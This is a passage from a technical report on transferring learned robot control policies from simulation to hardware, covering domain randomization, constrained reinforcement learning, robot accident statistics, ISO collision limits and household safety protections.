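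Fitting a simulator's parameters to data from the real robot can correct wrong values, but it can't add effects that the simulator leaves out. A fitted value may be compensating for a missing effect, and it may stop working when the robot moves differently. The right values also change as gears wear, motors warm up and batteries age.

A residual model addresses missing effects. It keeps the simulator and trains a neural network to predict the remaining error:

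next state = simulator's prediction + learned correction

Aljalbout and colleagues describe a network of this kind that adds aerodynamic forces missing from the physical model of a quadrotor in fast flight. Other methods correct the command instead, by learning which real command produces the motion the simulated command was supposed to produce. A learned motor model applies the idea to a single component, using a motor's recent commands and movement to predict the torque it will deliver.

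Each of these corrections needs data from the robot, so training in a corrected simulator still requires running the robot, if only for slow, scripted tests in an empty room. If those tests recorded only dry plates, the network has no data on how a wet one slips.

### Training over many simulated variants

Domain randomization leaves the gap in place and trains one policy to tolerate it. Each simulated copy of the robot gets its own friction, masses, delays and other properties, drawn at random from ranges that engineers choose. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, combine this with the cost limit of a CMDP. If ξ stands for one set of properties, the problem is to find the policy π that solves

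maximise E_ξ[J_r(π, ξ)] subject to E_ξ[J_c(π, ξ)] ≤ d

where E_ξ is the average over the simulated variants. The other symbols are those of the CMDP, with reward and cost now depending on the variant.

Suppose a gripper lifts a 400-gram plate between two fingers. The plate weighs 3.9 newtons, and friction can hold up to 2μN, where N is each finger's squeezing force. In training, the coefficient of friction μ is drawn uniformly between 0.4 and 0.8, and the reward is higher for a gentler grip. If the policy must never drop a plate, it learns to squeeze with about 5 newtons, which is just enough to hold the plate when μ is 0.4.

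If the real coefficient is 0.5, inside the training range, friction can hold 5 newtons and the plate stays up. The policy does not need the exact value. If the plate is wet and the real coefficient is 0.2, friction can hold only 2 newtons and the plate falls. Extending the training range down to 0.2 would prevent the fall, but the policy would then squeeze every plate with about 10 newtons, four times what the driest ones need. If thin plates crack at 8 newtons, no fixed grip force works across the whole range.

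A real coefficient inside the range is not always safe either, because the cost limit applies to an average over many simulated worlds. Suppose the limit allows a drop in 10 per cent of lifts. A grip of 4.5 newtons meets it, since that grip fails only when the coefficient is below about 0.44, which is 9 per cent of the range. But a robot whose real plates have a coefficient of 0.42 would drop every plate.

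A policy that responds to what it senses can do better than a fixed grip, for example by squeezing harder when it detects the plate slipping. In rapid motor adaptation, one of the methods in the survey, another network estimates hidden properties such as friction from the robot's recent experience, and the policy adjusts to the estimate. Engineers still have to choose which properties to vary and by how much.

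According to *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), training across wide ranges of simulated parameters produces robust but inefficient policies. The paper proposes letting the policy keep adapting after deployment, within safety limits. SLAC, another learning method, also pre-trains in simulation and then learns on the robot. The company Humanoid has chosen to train on hardware.

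### Why walking transfers well

Walking is among the clearest successes of simulation training. Figure AI's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how the company used only simulation to teach its humanoid robot, Figure 02, to walk. Thousands of virtual robots with different physical properties practised in parallel, producing years of experience in a few hours. They walked on varied terrain, where they tripped, slipped and were shoved. They earned reward for copying recorded human walking, keeping to the commanded speed, using little power and withstanding disturbances.

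Figure then ran the policy on physical robots without further training, and ten of them walked with the same network. A conventional feedback loop helped the policy by correcting the motors' torque at least a thousand times a second. The company doesn't report how often the robots fell, so its account shows that the approach works but not how reliably.

Walking will probably transfer from simulation better than handling varied objects. Much of a walking robot's dynamics comes from its own body, whose dimensions and masses the manufacturer knows. The ground varies, but a few numbers for slope, height and friction describe much of that variation. In a kitchen, each object has its own shape, weight, surface and stiffness. Figure's walking policy also relies on sensing the robot's own body, which avoids the difficulty of simulating realistic camera images. Walking also offers frequent chances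 to recover, because the next step can correct a badly placed foot, whereas a dropped glass may break.

Recent results support this explanation only in part, and they show that walking does not automatically transfer from simulation to a real robot. As and colleagues trained policies for the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, and tested each in ten physical trials. Policies from their method, which builds on domain randomization, never fell. Those from a competing method that used a single simulated environment followed their commands in only 12 per cent of trials and fell in the rest. As and colleagues suspect that the lack of randomization caused the falls, although the learning methods also differed in other ways.

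*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language-action models on household handling tasks, such as stacking objects and clearing the path of a drawer. Even after training on demonstrations of the tasks, two of the models completed only about 32 per cent of them in simulation. Poor handling on a physical robot may therefore come from an unskilled policy as well as from the sim-to-real gap. The survey also lists skills that did transfer, including assembly and turning objects within a robotic hand. These tasks use known objects, so engineers can describe much of the variation in advance, as they can for walking, but a household robot meets objects that nobody has modelled.

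### Whether safety limits still hold on hardware

A robot can walk well and still exceed its safety limits. In the experiments by As and colleagues, the Go1 incurred a cost whenever a joint moved beyond 75 per cent of its permitted angle, because extreme positions can make the legs hit each other. A policy trained with ordinary domain randomization kept this cost within budget in simulation but not on the physical robot, even though it walked about as well as one trained with the safer method. A different learning algorithm gave the same result.

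As and colleagues found the same problem with a remote-controlled race car, testing each policy in five physical trials. The cost rose with the energy of any collision and also counted leaving the track area. The randomized policy stayed within the cost limit in simulation but exceeded it on the real car. It also scored worse than the safer policy, because it drove fast and often overshot its target.

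In a simulated version of the test, As and colleagues widened the range of the car's throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the policy still broke the limit. The training simulator left out the forces between tyres and ground, and changing the throttle probably cannot reproduce them. Setting the budget to zero during training lowered the cost on the real car, but it stayed too high because the algorithm never found a policy that met this stricter limit.

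He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, report exact rates for a wheeled robot driving among obstacles. They trained the policy with a limit on the average cost of the worst tenth of runs, so that good runs could not compensate for bad ones. They then moved the policy to a physical Jackal robot in a laboratory laid out like the simulation and ran 500 trials.

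| Measure | Simulation | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the goal | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Runs with a collision | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| States rated safe | 99.1% | 99.2% |

To rate a state, a program calculates which actions the policy might choose if its sensors were slightly wrong, and checks a sample of them for collisions within the next moment. He and colleagues take the steady rating as evidence that the policy keeps its safety margins on hardware. But the rating hardly reflects the 40 or so collisions in the 500 trials, because 91 per cent of states passed the check even in runs that ended in a collision. If all runs were equally long, the 9 per cent of unsafe states in those 8 per cent of runs would lower the overall rating by only 0.7 points.

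The increase in collisions is uncertain because the simulated rate varied considerably between training runs. The simulated robot was also a different model, a TurtleBot3, so the change of robot may account for part of the increase.

A safety filter outside the policy can prevent collisions that the policy alone would cause. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), a robot drove to places named in written instructions while a filter checked its actions against readings from a laser distance sensor. In 18 physical runs, the robot never collided and reached its goal 61.1 per cent of the time, compared with 77.1 per cent in simulation. With the filter off, it succeeded equally often but collided in 27.8 per cent of runs. Errors in the robot's estimated position explain part of the drop in success from simulation, but they did not affect the filter, which used only the measured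 distance to obstacles.

This result favours combining simulation training with conventional safety engineering. But 18 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 15 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Obstacles are also comparatively easy to detect. A laser sensor cannot measure how hard a gripper squeezes a glass, so the same filter would not protect the glass.

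For tasks with more contact, Peng and colleagues directly compared safety violations in simulation with those on a physical Franka robot arm. They tested three policies in twelve matched combinations of policy, task and conditions, with 30 runs of each combination in both settings. The correlation between simulated and physical rates was 0.91 for task success but 0.09 for safety violations, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. The same kinds of mistake occurred in both settings, such as knocking over an object before opening a drawer, but the simulated rate did not predict how often they happened on the arm.

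The second figure may exaggerate the problem. The physical scenes only roughly matched the simulated ones, and a human operator judged violations on the arm while a program judged them in simulation. A policy that breaks a rule 10 per cent of the time might easily do so once or five times in 30 runs. One of the two tasks had produced no violations in the main simulated test, so it may have offered little variation to compare. The policies had also learned by imitation, so the result applies to simulated safety tests more than to RL. Still, the result gives reason not to use a simulated violation rate as an estimate of the real one.

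Models with similar success rates in the simulator can also differ in safety. The two models that completed about 32 per cent of tasks broke a safety rule in 17.5 and 23.8 per cent of their runs. Models without the additional training looked safer than many trained ones, but in many of their runs they never touched the objects.

More simulated trials would not remove this uncertainty. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) reports 5,000 simulated episodes without a fall, an excessive impact or contact by any part other than the feet. That puts the failure rate below about 0.06 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, but only in that simulator and on its simple terrain. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) uses repeated simulated tests to identify the conditions in which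 a policy is safe. For a simulated quadrotor, the resulting region was 224 times as large as the one a mathematical proof could certify, but this result also depends on the simulator being accurate.

### Safe transfer when the gap has a limit

As and colleagues prove how much a limited error in the simulator can add to the real cost. In simplified form, their result is

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + [γL/(1 − γ)] × average model error

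The discount factor γ determines how much later costs count, and L is the largest rate at which the expected future cost can change with the robot's state. The model error is the distance between the simulated and real next states. If γ is 0.99 and L is 1, the factor in brackets is 99, so an average error of 0.001 per step can add about 0.1 to the total cost. A policy that only just meets its limit in simulation may therefore exceed it on the robot, even if the simulator is very accurate.

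Nobody can measure the model error for every state and action beforehand, so SPiDR runs several simulators with different physical properties from the same state and measures how much their predictions disagree. It adds this disagreement, weighted by λ, to the cost, so the policy learns to avoid manoeuvres with uncertain outcomes, such as driving very fast. On both physical robots, this kept the cost within the limit, which ordinary domain randomization had exceeded. In the simulated tests, eight simulators were enough to measure the disagreement.

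The guarantee holds only if the added cost is at least as large as the effect of the true error. Simulators that all leave out the same effect can agree and still be wrong. The method still worked in the simulated car test, where every training simulator left out tyre forces. Other missing effects may produce less disagreement among the simulators.

Choosing λ is also difficult. As and colleagues start with a large value and reduce it during trials on the physical robot until the measured cost is close to the limit. If the starting value is large enough, even the first trial is safe, but engineers need to know something about the simulator's accuracy to choose that value.

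*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) presents Dejavu, a method that does not require trusting the simulator. It assumes that a safe older policy is already running on the robot. A new policy trains in simulation, and Dejavu estimates the new policy's real cost from recordings of the older one before the new policy controls the robot.

Dejavu estimates the new policy's cost from recordings of the old one by giving more weight to actions that the new policy would choose more often. Suppose the old policy grips firmly in half of its attempts and the new one would do so in 90 per cent. Each recorded firm grip then counts 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times, and each light grip counts 0.2 times. The weights multiply over a sequence of actions. Ten firm grips in a row would have a weight of about 357, so a few recordings can dominate the estimate. The method therefore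 works best when the new policy behaves much like the old one. Dejavu also caps the weights, and the estimated cost can be too low when a weight reaches the cap.

The new policy takes over only when an upper bound on its cost falls below the limit. A poor simulator does not weaken this safety guarantee, but it can increase the amount of data needed. For example, suppose the real limit is 10 and the policy keeps its simulated cost below 7. If the gap between simulation and reality adds at most 2, the margin is at least 1. If the gap could add 4, the policy may have no margin and never take over. When random variation in the recordings is the main difficulty, halving the margin requires about four times as many recordings.

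Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks, using one simulator for training and a deliberately different one in place of reality. Dejavu was allowed a 10 per cent chance of ever installing a policy that exceeded the cost limit, and it stayed within that allowance. A constrained-training method that learned directly in the second simulator earned more reward but often exceeded the cost limit. SPiDR also stayed safe but earned less reward than Dejavu.

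Two of the tasks had a budget of 10 million steps of recorded experience, which a physical robot taking 50 steps a second would need 56 hours to collect. The guarantee also requires the real dynamics to stay the same, but a household robot's gears wear and its surroundings change. A limit on expected cost still permits a rare, serious accident.

### Useful models and rare errors

Successful transfer shows that a robot can often do its task even though its true dynamics are not known exactly. The most accurate model is not always the most useful. Aljalbout and colleagues describe experiments in which a model that was accurate mainly near good solutions led to better control than one that was uniformly accurate. In other work, choosing a simulator's parameters for the robot's performance worked better than choosing the physically most likely values. Unknown dynamics alone therefore remain a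 weak reason for a robot to learn by trial and error on the job.

Not knowing a robot's true dynamics matters more for safety than for ordinary operation, because a model can be accurate enough for ordinary operation and still be wrong in the situations that cause harm. *Real-DRL* (2025) similarly argues that methods for reducing the sim-to-real gap help, but that no one can be sure a physical system is safe while unknown gaps remain.

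Success rates from short trials cannot show that dangerous errors are rare enough. A robot that makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 tasks has a 99 per cent chance of completing 100 trials without making one. At 1,000 tasks a day, it would still make such an error about every ten days. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, engineers would need about 30,000 independent trials without a dangerous error. The largest hardware test described here had 500 trials. A simulator can run 30,000 quickly, but the results are useful evidence only if dangerous errors are about as frequent in the simulator as on the robot. The comparisons by He and colleagues and by Peng and colleagues give little reason to assume that they are.

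## Injury records, collision limits and safety standards

Factories have used robots since the early 1960s, so their accident records cover far more working hours than any trial of a learned policy. These records confirm that robots injure and kill people, which supports the premise about harm. They do not show whether robots that learn are more dangerous than robots that follow a fixed program, because no official count records the type of controller.

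### How often robots hurt people at work

In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) counted these deaths for the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US research agency. The official census of fatal work injuries had no separate code for robots, so Layne searched its descriptions for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", and read each match to confirm that a robot was involved. Layne believes the total is probably too low because the search missed any death whose description used none of the search words.

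US employers must report amputations and hospital admissions to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) uses those reports to study severe accidents. Insurance claims also cover milder injuries. For *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (2026), Suresh, Konda and colleagues found 2,399 possible cases by keyword, and three reviewers read each one. DGUV's *Industrieroboter* (2015) gives figures from Germany's statutory accident insurers, and *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* covers South Korea.

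| Source | Place and period | Count | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | United States, 1992–2017 | 41 deaths | 34 with stationary robots, 7 with mobile robots |
| Sanders and colleagues | United States, 2015–2022 | 77 severe accidents | 54 with stationary robots, 23 with mobile robots |
| Suresh and colleagues | Ohio, 2001–2020 | 1,076 claims | 85% involved only medical care or at most a week off work |
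| DGUV | Germany, 2005–2012 | About 276 accidents a year | More than three days off work; includes automatic machines and transfer lines |
| *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* | South Korea, 2009–2019 | 369 accidents | 355 in manufacturing |

Sanders and colleagues report that stationary robots mainly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso, while mobile robots mainly caused fractures of the legs and feet. The Ohio claims cover a wider range of events, including back strain from lifting robot parts and falls near a robot. The robot had no power in at least 19 per cent of the claims. A moving object struck the worker in 28 per cent of claims, and equipment caught or squeezed the worker in another 13 per cent.

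In Germany, the number of installed robots rose from 126,000 to about 162,000 over the period, so there were roughly two reportable accidents a year for every 1,000 robots. A fact sheet from Uni Kassel puts the number of severe accidents at 7 a year, or about one for every 20,000 robots, and compares the total with some 932,000 accidents of all kinds at German workplaces. The rate for robots alone must be lower, because the count includes other machines. Schmersal (2018), a manufacturer of safety equipment, quotes the insurers' figure for robots alone as 183 accidents in 2015. But most of these robots worked behind fences, so we can infer little from the rate about the risk from a robot that shares a kitchen with a family.

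The risk per robot seems to have fallen. US deaths stayed at seven to nine in each five-year period (six years for the first), while yearly robot installations worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000. In Ohio, claims fell by 51 per cent over twenty years. Suresh and colleagues think new safety standards may have contributed, but they could not calculate rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers. Fewer people working near robots would also have reduced claims.

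The reviewers also classify 76 per cent of the Ohio claims as collaborative. This figure is weak evidence against modern arms that work without a fence, because the label covers any shared application, such as welding or handling materials, and many of the claims predate the standards for collaborative arms, which appeared in 2012 and 2016. In more than half of the claims, the reviewers could not tell whether the robot had a cage.

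The share of accidents that involved learned controllers is unknown. Layne judged that most of the deaths involved traditional industrial robots, and the dates make learned control unlikely in most of the older cases. Better coding of accident records would help, because OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the word "robot" include both a worker whom a robot arm crushed to death in February 2024 and an employee who died of natural causes. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* calls for a standard classification of robot injuries. To show whether learning was involved, that classification would have to record the type of controller and whether the policy was still changing.

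### Clearing faults

Robots are most dangerous when a person intervenes to fix a problem. Matthias Umbreit, a robot safety specialist at a German accident insurer, reports that more than three quarters of accidents at industrial robot systems from 2010 to 2018 happened while workers were clearing faults (2021, in *Industrierobotik*). Among the 41 US deaths, at least 24 occurred during maintenance. In 12 of the 17 maintenance cases where the description specifies the work, the task was freeing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

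*Une étude des accidents en automatisme* (Dei Svaldi and Charpentier, 2004) describes a worker who was cleaning a turntable cell when the machinery caught his cloth. As he tried to pull it free, his arm crossed a light beam that triggered the machine's movement, and a chain drew in his fingers. The case is one of 457 French accidents between 1985 and 2000 involving automated equipment of all kinds, not only robots. The database they come from does not include every accident, so it cannot be used to calculate an accident rate.

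Factories use lockout to prevent such accidents. Workers cut the power and lock the switch so that nobody can restart the machine. A family is unlikely to do this every time a plate gets stuck.

A physical robot that is still exploring drops objects, jams and needs somebody to put things back, and each failure can bring a person within its reach. It may therefore expose people to more danger than a robot running a finished policy, even if its movements are no more violent. The accident data do not show whether this is so, but they do suggest that a safety assessment should count how often people have to intervene, as well as how often the robot hits something.

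### Recent incidents and who controlled the motion

Individual cases show that a particular harm can happen, but not how often it does. News coverage of humanoid robots has also made it easy to blame AI for accidents that had other causes.

In June 2026, a humanoid robot kicked a kindergarten-age boy in the stomach during a martial arts show at an amusement park in Xinjiang, China. The boy had leaned in close during a spinning kick and was not seriously hurt, according to the Yonhap news agency, cited in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026). Local media identified the robot as a Unitree G1. Engineers said it was functioning "as intended", according to *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026).

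Lim describes the moves in such shows as programmed. If so, the robot kicked as part of its routine, without reacting to the child. A learned controller may still have kept it balanced, since a policy can learn to follow specified movements, as Figure's walking policy learned to copy recorded walking. Neither article settles whether the robot used one. A fence, or a sensor that stopped the show when someone came near, would have addressed the hazard with either kind of controller. According to Lim, a G1 had injured another child in March by swinging its arm during a dance.

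Two cases at Tesla involve factory robots. Ivanova (2023), in *A Tesla factory robot reportedly attacked a worker and left them bleeding*, covers an injury at the company's plant in Austin, Texas. The word "attacked" implies intent, which an industrial robot does not have. The other case is a lawsuit from September 2025, in which a technician seeks $51 million from Tesla and the robot maker FANUC. Plant Services' *Tesla targeted by $51 million lawsuit* (2025) reports the technician's claim that a robot arm knocked him out while he and an engineer were taking it apart. Today's General Counsel's *Tesla Assembly-Line Robot Lawsuit Raises Major Safety Questions* (2025) adds that the robot had come from the Model 3 production line and the arm allegedly released without warning. The robot was not doing its production task at the time, so a better task policy would probably not have prevented the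 alleged accident.

In a lawsuit against Figure AI, a former engineer alleges that the company fired him after he warned that its humanoids could exert enough force to fracture a human skull (OECD, *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks*, 2025). His warning was about a possible injury rather than an actual one.

The operator of a remotely controlled robot may not see everyone near it, and NIOSH recommends considering a spotter to assist. None of the incidents above has been confirmed to result from remote operation or a learned policy. This is weak evidence that learned policies are safe, because few robots using them have worked among the public and news reports often omit how the robot was controlled.

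### How hard a robot may hit someone

When people and robots share a space, some contact is likely, so engineers need to know how much force is acceptable. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, sets force and pressure limits for different parts of the body. The pressure limits draw on a study by the German accident insurers and the University of Mainz, summarised by Umbreit (2019) in *Mensch-Roboter-Kollaboration*. In the study, a device pressed a probe against the skin of 100 volunteers and stopped when the feeling of pressure turned into pain. The limits are therefore meant to keep any pain slight, and they lie well below the forces that break bones.

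To estimate the force of a collision, the specification treats the body part as a spring. All the energy of the relative motion goes into compressing it:

½mv² = F²/(2k), so F = v√(mk)

Here v is the relative speed, k is the stiffness of the body part and F is the peak force. The reduced mass m combines the effective masses of the robot and the body part:

m = (m_robot × m_body) / (m_robot + m_body)

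A light hand moves away when something hits it, which reduces the force of the impact. The specification calculates the robot's effective mass as its payload plus half the mass of its moving parts.

Suppose the dishwasher robot's arm has 15 kg of moving parts and holds a 0.5 kg plate. Its effective mass is 8 kg. The hand has an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, so the reduced mass is 0.56 kg. At half a metre per second, the force is

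F = 0.5 × √(0.56 × 75,000) ≈ 102 newtons

The same calculation for other parts of the body gives these results, with the limits, stiffnesses and body masses from the specification:

| Body part | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) | Limit for a brief blow (N) | Force at 0.5 m/s (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 75 | 0.6 | 280 | 102 |
| Forearm | 40 | 2 | 320 | 126 |
| Chest | 25 | 40 | 280 | 204 |
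| Abdomen | 10 | 40 | 220 | 129 |
| Forehead | 150 | 4.4 | None permitted | 326 |

The arm stays within the limits for the hand, forearm, chest and abdomen. At 0.7 metres per second, it would exceed the limit for the chest. The limit for the forehead is 130 newtons for steady pressure, with no higher allowance for a brief blow. Even at 0.25 metres per second, the arm would hit the forehead with 163 newtons. Umbreit therefore recommends keeping the head and neck out of a collaborative robot's workspace.

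Trapping is worse than a free collision. A hand against a worktop cannot move away, so the force depends on the robot's full effective mass of 8 kg. At half a metre per second, this raises the force to about 387 newtons, well above the 280-newton limit. The limit also drops to 140 newtons if the robot keeps pressing.

The formula leaves out padding on the robot, which would lower the force, and motors that keep pushing after contact, which would raise it. It also leaves out the shape of the object. A force of 50 newtons from a flat palm is harmless, but through a chipped edge of 1 by 5 millimetres it produces 1,000 newtons per square centimetre, while the limits for a brief blow to the hand are between 380 and 600 newtons per square centimetre. A force limit that is safe for an empty gripper may therefore be unsafe when the gripper is holding something.

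The limits apply to healthy adults at work. Lim gives the force of a G1's kick as about 100 newtons, without saying how it was measured. That is less than half the adult limit for a blow to the abdomen, yet the boy doubled over in pain. Experts quoted in the article warn that such a force can sometimes damage a young child's organs. If the figure is roughly right, a robot could meet the limits for factory workers and still be unsafe around children.

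### When the robot falls

A robot that balances on two legs can injure someone simply by falling over. If it weighs 70 kg and its centre of mass drops by 0.7 metres, it releases

E = mgh = 70 × 9.81 × 0.7 ≈ 480 joules

For comparison, a blow to the chest at the 280-newton limit stores only about 1.6 joules in the spring of the collision model. Even a small fraction of the energy in a fall could exceed the collision limits, though the floor may absorb much of that energy and a person may receive only a glancing blow. The top of the robot also falls faster than its middle. The tip of a rigid 1.4-metre pole that topples from upright hits the ground at 6.4 metres per second, more than twelve times the speed in the collision example.

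Cutting the power stops most factory arms, because brakes lock the joints and the base is bolted to the floor. A balancing robot uses its motors to stay upright, so cutting the power can make it fall. It needs to keep moving until it reaches a stable position, such as kneeling. It has little time to do this, since the same pole, released at a lean of three degrees, reaches 60 degrees in a little over a second. A robot that trips over a toy may have to choose both where and how to fall.

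*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025, including work on controllers that cope with falls and hardware failures. Most of the studies dealt with physical safety. Sárosi also found that research was slow to adopt the relevant safety standards.

### Protections designed for factories

The simplest protection is a fence with an interlocked gate. When a technician has to work inside the fence, the robot runs in a special mode at no more than 250 millimetres per second. The technician also holds a three-position enabling switch that permits motion only in the middle position. The robot stops if the technician lets go of the switch or clenches it in panic.

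Umbreit describes four ways of working with a robot without a fence:

- With hand guiding, a person steers the robot directly while holding an enabling switch.
- With speed and separation monitoring, sensors measure the distance to people and the robot slows down as they approach.
- With a protective stop, the robot halts when somebody enters its area and stays still until they leave.
- With power and force limiting, contact may happen, but the robot stops when the force or pressure exceeds a limit.

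The parts of the control system that carry out these functions must be more reliable than ordinary robot software. Usually, a single fault must not disable the protection, and a dangerous failure must be expected less than once in a million hours. Two channels often perform the same check and compare results. These requirements cover random hardware faults and certain design errors, but they don't guarantee that the chosen speed or distance suits the situation.

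Distance monitoring takes a lot of space. Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, a common design value, while the robot's hand approaches at 1 metre per second. The robot needs 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to stop. Meanwhile, the person covers 64 centimetres and the hand about 25, so the robot must start reacting when they are about 89 centimetres apart. The distance must also allow for an outstretched arm and sensor errors. Umbreit notes that even factories usually lack the space for the standard distances.

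For force limiting, inspectors test the actual application instead of relying on the formula. They place a force sensor, a spring and a layer of rubber in the robot's path to imitate a part of the body, and a thin film records the pressure. Common problems include sharp edges on the gripper and a robot that moves too fast where it could trap a person. The test must be repeated after every change to the program and every software update, and at least once a year because parts wear.

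That rule is hard to apply to a robot that learns. If its policy updates every night, the robot might need new collision measurements every day. An engineer can avoid repeating them after each update by testing the worst motion that an independent speed and force limiter permits. But the measurements also depend on the object in the gripper, and a household robot picks up new objects all day.

### Which protections work at home

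Fences do not work in a home, except perhaps for a robot confined to a cupboard or laundry room. Speed and separation monitoring works where there is enough space, but in a kitchen with a one-metre aisle, the robot in the calculation would have to stop nearly every time someone walked in. It could wait until the room was empty, which may be acceptable for unloading a dishwasher but not for helping a person out of a chair.

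Force limiting suits a home better because it needs little space and does not rely on a camera recognising a person. It works best for light, slow, padded arms. The main difficulty is protecting the head. A factory can keep heads out of the workspace by mounting the robot low and training the staff, but in a home a toddler's head may be level with the dishwasher rack, and a toddler cannot be trained to stay clear.

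A protective stop remains useful for a robot on a fixed or wheeled base. It is less dependable for a balancing robot, and it can be dangerous for any robot that is holding someone. Umbreit lists being trapped after a safety stop as a separate hazard and recommends a button that releases the robot's joints. An injured person living alone may be unable to reach the button.

Households also lack the organisation that supports these devices in factories. Umbreit's recommendations for collaborative robots include training workers, allowing only healthy people to work with the robots, accompanying visitors and inspecting the equipment every year. A manufacturer that sells a robot to a family cannot assume that any of this will happen.

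### The rules and their gaps

The current standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218:2025, replaced the 2011 edition. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the complete application, including the gripper, the workpieces and the surroundings. Part 2 also includes the guidance on collaborative work previously in ISO/TS 15066. The division matters because the same arm may be safe carrying sponges but dangerous carrying knives.

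ISO 10218 does not apply to household robots. DGUV advised in 2015 that engineers could use the standard's requirements for other robots where no suitable standard existed. Some machines, such as robotic lawnmowers, already had their own standards, but DGUV warned against applying those to other service robots.

ISO 13482, published in 2014, is more relevant to household robots. It covers personal care robots, including mobile servants, robots that assist a person's movements and robots that carry people. By 2025 ISO was preparing a revision that would extend it to service robots more generally. ISO was also drafting ISO 25785-1 for robots that need active control to stay upright, but its planned scope is industrial mobile robots, so it would not directly cover household humanoids.

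The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, is law rather than a voluntary standard. It is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Umbreit noted in 2019 that the directive did not require manufacturers of industrial robot systems to get an outside test, even for collaborative applications. The regulation requires an independent assessment when a safety function relies on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour".

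The category covers only safety functions that themselves learn. If a learned policy moves the plates but a conventional controller limits the arm's speed and force, this requirement does not apply. It may apply when a neural network determines whether a person is close enough for the robot to stop. The wording is unclear about whether it covers a network that learned before the sale and no longer changes.

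Other requirements apply to the machine as a whole. The manufacturer's risk assessment must consider hazards that could arise when the machine's behaviour evolves as intended. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. These rules permit learning after sale, but the manufacturer must decide in advance how far the learning may go. The manufacturer could find it difficult to define the task narrowly enough to assess if the robot is meant to cope with unfamiliar objects.

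The law thus gives manufacturers a reason to keep learning out of the safety functions. The Uni Kassel fact sheet adds the technical reason that the behaviour of AI-based safety systems is hard to predict, so established product safety methods cannot measure how well these systems reduce risk.

### Protecting people from an untrusted policy

Many safety engineers would conclude from this that certified protection should limit what the robot can do, and that the policy can be left unrestricted within those limits. In the collision example, an independent controller that holds the arm to half a metre per second limits the force of a blow to an unclamped hand to about 102 newtons, whether the commands come from a fixed program, a well-trained policy or a random number generator.

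The argument is strong because it avoids most of the problem of unknown dynamics. The controller needs the arm's speed, mass and stopping time, which the manufacturer can measure, but not a prediction of how a wet plate will slide. The same approach works during exploration, and some companies already use force-triggered stops while their robots learn. The accident data provide some indirect support, since most accidents at German robot systems happened while people were clearing faults, when many of the normal protections may not have applied.

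Limits on a robot's speed and force do not prevent every kind of harm. A slow, gentle arm can put a pan on the edge of a stove, leave water on the floor or hand a child a knife without any force sensor registering a dangerous contact. Capping speed does not help when a glass is already falling, and stopping may make matters worse when the robot is carrying boiling water or supporting a frail person on the stairs. Mathematical safety filters can restrict more than speed and force, but they need a model to predict what will happen next.

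Engineers can respond by designing a better safe state for each situation. The robot might put the pan down, lower the person into a chair, or kneel before switching off. These actions require skill, and the robot may have to perform them on an unfamiliar surface or with an unfamiliar load. The cautious fallback policy that takes over when a limit is at risk is then subject to some of the same unknown dynamics as the policy it replaces, which makes it much harder to certify than a switch that cuts the power.

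Frequent stops are also a problem because an owner whose robot halts forty times while unloading one dishwasher may turn off the protection or reach in to finish the job while the arm is still powered. A policy trained without the limits can cause many such stops, even if each one works correctly. If training penalizes each stop, the policy can learn to slow down before it reaches a person, choose a clearer route or wait, which is a reason to add constrained training to external limits.

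## What can be proved about safe learning when the dynamics are unknown

To avoid the harms that speed and force limits don't prevent, a learning robot must predict what each action will do and rule out the dangerous ones before trying them. A proof that these predictions keep the robot within its limits is useful in a kitchen only to the extent that its assumptions are realistic there.

### Why the first action requires prior knowledge

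Without any knowledge of a machine's dynamics, nobody can guarantee that its first action is safe. Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, make this point about one of the simplest systems that a machine could learn to control. It has a single position x and a single control u:

next x = ax + bu + noise

Suppose that a is 1.5 and there is no noise. The position then moves away from zero unless the control pushes it back, much as a leaning robot topples further unless its motors respond. If x is 0.8 and has to stay between −1 and 1, then

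next x = 1.2 + bu

Doing nothing breaks the limit, because it takes x to 1.2. The safe actions run from −2.2 to −0.2 if b is +1, and from 0.2 to 2.2 if b is −1. These ranges do not overlap, so no action is safe for both values. A better algorithm would not help engineers who don't know b, because it would have to choose an action before it had any data.

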